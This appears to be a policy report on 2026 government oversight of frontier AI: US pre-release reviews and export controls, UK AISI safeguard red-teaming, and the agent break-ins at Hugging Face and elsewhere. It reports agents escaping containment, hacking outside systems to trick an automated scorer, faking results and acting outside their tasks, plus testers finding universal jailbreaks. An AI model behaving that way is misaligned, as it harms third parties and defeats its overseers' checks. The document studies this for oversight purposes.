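The order also states that its section on the review does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This protects companies less than it may seem to, because the clause limits only that section and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced into the review would have to sue under some other law.

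The joint choice of partners comes closest to shared decision-making, but the order does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. It also does not cover what should happen if the agencies find that a model is dangerous.

### From 90 days to 30

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By May participation had become voluntary, but the draft described in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* allowed the government up to 90 days. KRDO reported that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Ninety days is a long time for a developer that releases a new model every few months. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) mentions another worry, that sharing a model with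 Washington for so long might prevent a company from giving it to allied countries to test.

According to Lawfare, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that the order could have been "a blocker". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks were among those who had objected to the order, and that OpenAI supported it.

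Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia. The administration shortened the review period but changed little else of substance. A source told Axios that Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had secured the 30-day review period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had also pushed for the clause against licensing.

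Industry therefore had a good deal of influence on the terms, and the final period was much closer to the 14 days some companies wanted than to 90. But industry seems to have exerted much of that influence in private conversations with the president and his advisers. Ansell and Gash would call this lobbying, and it favours people the president already listens to.

### A framework that only participants can read

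On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials presented it to companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, even though the order had called for designing the framework with developers. OpenAI had said in June that it was working with the administration on the framework, so companies may have contributed ideas without seeing the text.

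*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. If they first saw the details that day, they were closer to accepting terms than to writing them.

The White House has kept the framework's text private, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Several offices take part in each review, and they must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, which should reassure companies worried about theft.

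Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. This spares their developers a delay but leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo. If a reviewer later finds a serious flaw, a company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. The results are then more likely to apply to what customers get. But a company that submits a nearly finished model has little time to fix a serious problem before its planned release date.

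Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a fear that companies that officials did not brief will not volunteer for the review because they know too little about it. By September, a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

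Publishing the tests could let developers train models to do well on them and show hostile governments which abilities worry the NSA. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long handled this problem by publishing the thresholds that trigger controls, such as encryption key lengths or computing performance, while keeping the assessment methods secret. She thinks officials could publish a similar threshold for AI. Outsiders currently can't check the rules or the results, since CAISI has also stopped publishing its own assessments.

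### Which models the government has reviewed or held back

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the only model publicly reported to have gone through the review since August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process" on 2 September, the day before the model's release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). It is unclear whether the review delayed Astra or led to any changes. The government had intervened more forcefully before the framework existed.

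| Model | What the government did in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access, in spring | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Issued an export-control directive on 12 June | Fable offline for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI in June to limit the launch | About two weeks of restricted access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before release | No restriction reported |

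Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, and wanted to add 70 more. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the White House objected on national-security grounds and also questioned, as a customer would, whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

The directive on Fable 5 was a legal order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the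 partner that reported it.

Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government has not published the evidence that would let others check the company's assessment. Anthropic had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but cooperating with officials did not protect it from a sudden shutdown.

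The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The executive order had not required approval, but its clause against preclearance did not apply to the export controls because they came from a separate power.

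Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls this the first such request before an American company's launch. OpenAI agreed and described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability, but complained that the process kept its best tools from customers and "cyber defenders". Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

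When officials made this request, Fable had been offline for almost two weeks. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought caution was sensible, because it wanted good relations with the White House, or because it had seen what could happen if it refused. Its public statement is consistent with all three reasons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's leverage as a customer is clearest in a dispute that began before the order. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media. Anthropic refused to remove the two limits.

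In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. Anthropic therefore stood to lose business with other companies as well as the Pentagon.

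The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One statute defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a government system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under this law was illegal. She wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, as quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of an ABC News report.

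The other statute covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that motives were irrelevant under this statute. They also rejected its claim that the government had punished it for its speech.

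Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean to treat a contractor as a supply-chain risk for openly enforcing restrictions it had been honest about. The majority's reading gives the Pentagon much more power over suppliers, because many of them limit how customers may use their products.

After the appeal, Lin's ruling still stood, and Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review. Despite the dispute, Anthropic was among the companies meeting officials by 3 December to discuss a separate White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

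### Whether a company can refuse

The Pentagon case is an imperfect guide to the 30-day review, because Anthropic had refused a customer's terms, not a safety test. The appeals court's reasoning would not easily extend to a company that only declined the review, since declining does not change how its product works for the military. But Lin found that officials had used a security law to punish a critic, and her ruling did not lift the designation under the other statute. A company considering declining the review would have to take into account that it might be treated similarly, even if it expected to win in court eventually.

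Export controls threaten a release more directly than the prospect of legislation does. In the threatened-law model, a company that refuses an agreement risks a law that may take years to pass. Anthropic received its directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to comply at once. For a company planning a large launch, a month of review could easily seem preferable to a small chance of such an order. De Mooy suspects the companies made roughly this calculation over the summer.

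The threat of prosecution is weaker. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the instruction targets criminals and applies whether or not a developer joins the review. It could worry a company whose own AI agents had broken into someone's systems, though prosecutors would usually have to prove intent. There is no public sign that officials have threatened to prosecute a company for staying out.

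A developer can legally refuse the review, but it cannot be sure that refusing will have no consequences. Small firms may have more freedom in practice, because officials are less interested in their models. The leading developers have more to lose, and no public case shows what would happen if one of them refused.

Companies have generally supported the review despite this. Victoria Espinel, who heads the industry group Business Software Alliance, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Companies probably do want to find dangerous flaws, but those that depend on the government's goodwill also have a reason to praise the review in public.

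Critics disagree about whether the government has too much power or too little. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that letting officials help choose early users could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants the government to have the power to block releases. Under the voluntary framework, a company could release its model even after a bad result.

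Anthropic's position addresses part of both concerns. While objecting to the Fable directive, it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would remove companies' formal right to refuse, but it could give them published grounds, a deadline and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. It would not fully resolve Londoño's concern, since officials can also abuse a statutory power, but a court would at least have a standard to judge them by.

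Congress may take up the question. One bill De Mooy describes, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. The chairs could demand the text of the framework, though the administration might withhold the classified benchmark.

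## The UK AI Security Institute's access to models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British science and technology department, also tests unreleased models with their developers' consent. Most of these developers are American, and the British government can't block their exports or drop them from Pentagon contracts. They are therefore less likely to be acting out of fear of the government when they share secrets with UK AISI than when they accept the 30-day review in the United States.

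### The pledge at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer British researchers early access to new models, according to the New Statesman (2023). That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with the main AI companies. Under the agreement set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), developers accepted a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and governments accepted a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after release.

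The statement committed the companies to very little. None promised to hand over a model by a certain date, and nobody agreed on what should follow a bad result. In a press release, the UK government nevertheless presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies to decide alone whether their models were safe.

The statement also gave each government this role for models "developed within their countries", with a plan to share results with other countries where people would use the model. Read literally, this meant that the United States would test American models and might share the results with Britain. But Britain launched its own institute at the summit and wanted to test the models itself. To do so, it relied on a separate promise of pre-release access, which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had made before the summit, according to *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace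 Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI.

### How access has changed

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Meta's Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute relied on press reports to conclude that the voluntary agreements were beginning to break down. Those reports may have missed some tests, because companies often keep tests of unreleased models secret.

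Access then improved. OpenAI made an agreement with UK AISI in June 2024, according to Zhu, a reporter for the technology site BTW. That autumn the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 alongside its American counterpart. It later signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as expanding their existing collaboration. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

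In September 2026 UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, explains that the companies had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House.

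A senior American official called this the administration's policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But the policy did not block the institute's access completely. De Zoete said that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so they may or may not have included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident the tests would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

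### Skill and money without legal power

UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, including some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. The government promised another £120 million in its autumn 2026 Budget.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release and with attracting skilled staff despite paying less than private companies. AI safety non-profits in several countries use the institute's testing software. But the paper also points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, can't stop a release, and depends on developers' goodwill.

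The British government has other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. *Budget Bytes*, by techUK, a technology industry association that had lobbied for more money for UK AISI, describes a new national programme on AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide it with up to £200 million in model credits and access, about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The programme is separate from UK AISI, but a minister counting on the credits might hesitate to quarrel publicly with either company.

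### Testing safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic

The September 2025 posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described CAISI's tests also contain the best evidence of collaboration with UK AISI. Both companies had let the institute attack their safeguards, the filters and monitors meant to stop people from using a model to do harm.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the automated monitors that watch for dangerous content. An ordinary attacker, by contrast, sees only the finished product and may lose their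 account after a few suspicious requests.

OpenAI let the institute switch off some safeguards during testing. If an attack fails against a product with three layers of safeguards, an outsider can't tell which layer stopped it, or whether the other two would have. A tester who can turn the layers off one at a time can find out, and may discover that the product relies on a single good filter.

UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the cycle repeated. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's findings. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. OpenAI also fixed faulty settings that had let some harmful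 material pass unchecked.

Anthropic worked with both institutes in much the same way. It gave them early versions of its classifiers, models with every level of protection from none to full, and documents describing weaknesses it already knew about. The institutes could also see the classifiers' scores during testing. These scores show testers whether their last change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding, whereas a refusal looks the same whether the attack nearly succeeded or failed completely.

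At critical times, Anthropic and the government testers were in touch every day. When the testers found a general way around Anthropic's filters, the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, which took more work than blocking that one attack. The testers also questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed to support its view of the risks, so they had some influence on its methods as well as its software.

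The two sides decided together what to examine next and acted on the results. A contract to deliver a model for testing would require very little of this.

### Limits of the companies' evidence

Almost all of these details come from the companies, which were describing work that reflected well on them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access and calls the collaboration successful, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger, and that towards the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. UK AISI may well agree with all of this, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, so it would have a reason not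 to quibble in public.

The institute's own figures support the claim that safeguards improved. DSIT's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. In 2026, according to The Star, they needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, time a determined criminal could easily spare.

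These figures don't measure how much UK AISI contributed to the improvement. OpenAI also relied on other partners and more than 5,000 hours of testing in separate campaigns, and it would presumably have fixed many of the same faults eventually without UK AISI.

The companies also had much influence over the scope of the work. OpenAI's policies defined the biological misuse that UK AISI looked for, and both projects concerned safeguards, where a developer and a government want nearly the same thing. The companies and the institutes made joint decisions about tests and repairs, but neither company reports that the institutes had any say in when, or whether, to release a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while testing was still under way.

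### Whether a partner can publish bad news

UK AISI published several unwelcome results in 2026, even though it needs its partners' goodwill. In April it reported that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That month, ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned businesses in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that such models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. The institute still had access to Anthropic's Fable before the model's release in June.

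In August UK AISI published research on what it calls cheating, in which an AI agent acts outside its assigned task or breaks the testers' rules. The institute found that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

The most alarming results came on 1 December. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the test to last much longer. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI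 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

British officials openly stated that the test had limits. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when the results appeared, so its early customers did not have them when deciding whether to use it.

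A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking is partly good news for the company that made it, because it shows how capable the product is. The research on cheating is better evidence of the institute's independence, because few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins by their own agents that summer, so the general problem was publicly known. There is no public case of UK AISI warning the public before launch that a named product's safeguards were too weak, which would be a harder test of its independence.

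UK AISI tells outsiders more than CAISI now does, but it has been slow in dealing with Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Should the law require access?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that a test has little value if the tester can't block a dangerous model. It wanted UK AISI and other regulators to have that power and to be able to demand models, training data and documents. It worried that a company could submit one version for testing and release another that behaves differently. It proposed making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. It also suggested that an industry levy could help pay for the system, which was likely to cost more than £100 million a year.

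The Ada Lovelace Institute used medicines regulation as its model. Drug companies often help regulators decide how a clinical trial should measure success, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. If that works for medicines, an AI regulator could have the legal power to refuse approval and still work with companies on methods.

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that testers could usually do little more than send questions to a model through an ordinary interface. That criticism is now partly out of date. Testers had much greater access in the 2025 safeguard work, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists training data among the things it shared. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research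 group* (2026)). It praised UK AISI's technical skill but described its work as disconnected from regulatory action.

The main argument against compulsion is that UK AISI could lose the trust its best work depends on. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access to a range of leading models. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its documentation, but it can hardly make engineers share a half-finished prototype or discuss its faults every day. If the people receiving this information could block the product, the company's lawyers would probably want to check what engineers shared first.

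Nobody has tested this in Britain. A separate regulator might reduce the problem, because UK AISI could keep advising companies while the regulator made the decisions. Companies would still want to know whether what they told the institute would reach the regulator. They would have less reason to withhold information if the law already required them to report serious dangers.

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 is awkward for both sides of this debate. Years of trust did not get UK AISI access to the model, but a law that made testing a condition of selling in Britain would not have helped either, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to British customers. Any British law that did cover such models could leave a company with conflicting instructions from the British and US governments. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one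 another instead of leaving it to commercial contracts. That would address the cause of the September dispute more directly, if the US government were willing to give such a guarantee and keep it.

For now, a company that disappoints the British government mainly risks bad publicity. In August 2025, for example, 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025). Neither the lawmakers nor UK AISI could require the company to publish that information.

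Britain still has no comprehensive AI law. The Labour government had promised a bill, but by 2025 a party source was describing it as "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation, citing the scale of AI's threat to human rights. The same month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with its next debate scheduled for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support.

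Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". His main proposal was to amend a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected, in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that had been attacked. If the economists' model of threatened laws is right, developers have little reason to try to avoid a British law by offering UK AISI more access.

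Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement, which he hopes to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. President Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

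## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord

The British plan to make companies report serious AI incidents followed a summer in which agents from several American developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A company has little to gain from volunteering that its software attacked someone, so these incidents show whether companies would use the partnerships to tell governments bad news. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI for almost two years.

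### Who knew, and when

In the best-documented case, agents taking a test of hacking skills at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in mid-July. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish by themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's disclosure covered three organisations and tests going back to April.

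| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | OpenAI's models access an Australian Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI picks up unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
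| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its break-ins |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare access to the government |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of affected organisations |

OpenAI could not have warned its government partners during the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not know the attack was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by then (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), so the authorities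 first heard of the attack from the victim. Hugging Face waited about ten days after the break-in for OpenAI to confirm the cause (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

OpenAI seems to have told the US government about the breach soon after learning of it. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed source who said the company had been in contact with the government since it found out. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities". *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July.

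OpenAI did not name the authorities it had told, so it is unclear whether CAISI heard about the incident from the company or from the news. It is also unclear when UK AISI found out. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, but did not mention telling the institute about the break-in.

The Medicare case is more troubling because OpenAI knew about the access and took time to report it. The delay was between ten days and six weeks, depending on when in August the company found out. OpenAI was reviewing a lot of past activity and may have needed time to establish what its models had done. But the agency responsible for a health portal would presumably want an early warning, even an uncertain one, so it could check its own records.

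In late July OpenAI knew of four accounts that its models had entered during the Hugging Face attack and a few more from other tests, but its review kept finding more cases. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September, including some run by governments. Newspapers named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

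CAISI, OpenAI's government partner, is part of the Commerce Department, which OpenAI's models had affected. Still, notifying the people who run a government website is very different from reporting to a testing centre. Website staff need to know what to repair, while a testing centre could compare the incident with others and investigate whether the same fault exists at other developers.

### Why the partnerships were poorly placed to help

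Governments organised most of their testing and review around model releases. The more capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have reached an outside tester. Officials had looked at GPT-5.6 in June, before its launch, but OpenAI then ran the model internally with weaker safeguards to measure its hacking skills. A pre-release review could not show whether OpenAI would contain the model properly in a later experiment.

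Federal law also did not require companies to report the incident. Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws, which require little more than a summary even when they apply. They recommend extending the voluntary federal review to models that a company has begun to use internally. They also want a standard procedure that specifies what a company must report about an incident, to whom and by when.

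Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point to a fairly good record in July. OpenAI disclosed evidence against itself a day after finding it, and later published a 37-page report. Anthropic and Meta then admitted to incidents of their own. Heavy legal penalties might have made the companies less candid, and a loss of candor is also the main worry about compulsory testing in Britain.

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence for this view, however, because the victim had already told the public and the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long once it knew. Incidents that no victim had noticed are more informative. Anthropic's disclosure supports voluntary reporting if the affected organisations had not already found the break-ins, while the slow report about Medicare counts against it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they have found and not disclosed.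 Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask each developer how often its internal models exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those incidents it reported to a government.

### What outside investigators were allowed to see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a team of three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The company let them speak to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their unedited reasoning. OpenAI redacted parts of the published report, but the team stated that, apart from omissions noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

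The investigators had unusually good access, and it changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the required answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers as legitimate. Hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

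OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs from May and June and everything the company did after the attack ended. The investigators therefore could not check when OpenAI's staff first had reason to suspect their own agents or which authorities they told. The public has to rely on OpenAI for that information. Forlini adds that the company's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which other developers might have wanted to compare with their own.

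METR has since asked for more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. Without the training data, investigators can describe what an agent did but may be unable to explain why training produced that behaviour. Companies might reasonably hesitate to share this data with outsiders, because it is valuable and hard to protect once copied.

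In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company over a long period instead of arriving after an accident. An evaluator already there in June might have noticed that agents were behaving oddly, or asked why no alert had gone off.

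The company can still end this access, as it can with any private evaluator. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers two weeks before a launch that nobody is monitoring a group of agents. The company could fix the problem, but it could also restrict the evaluator's access or decline to renew the contract, and a confidentiality clause might stop the evaluator from explaining why they left. A fixed term would offer some protection, especially if the evaluator had a right to report serious dangers to a named agency. A determined company could still be unhelpful, but ending the arrangement would be slower and more visible.

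### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the White House commitments of 2023.

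The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls, which monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
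2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

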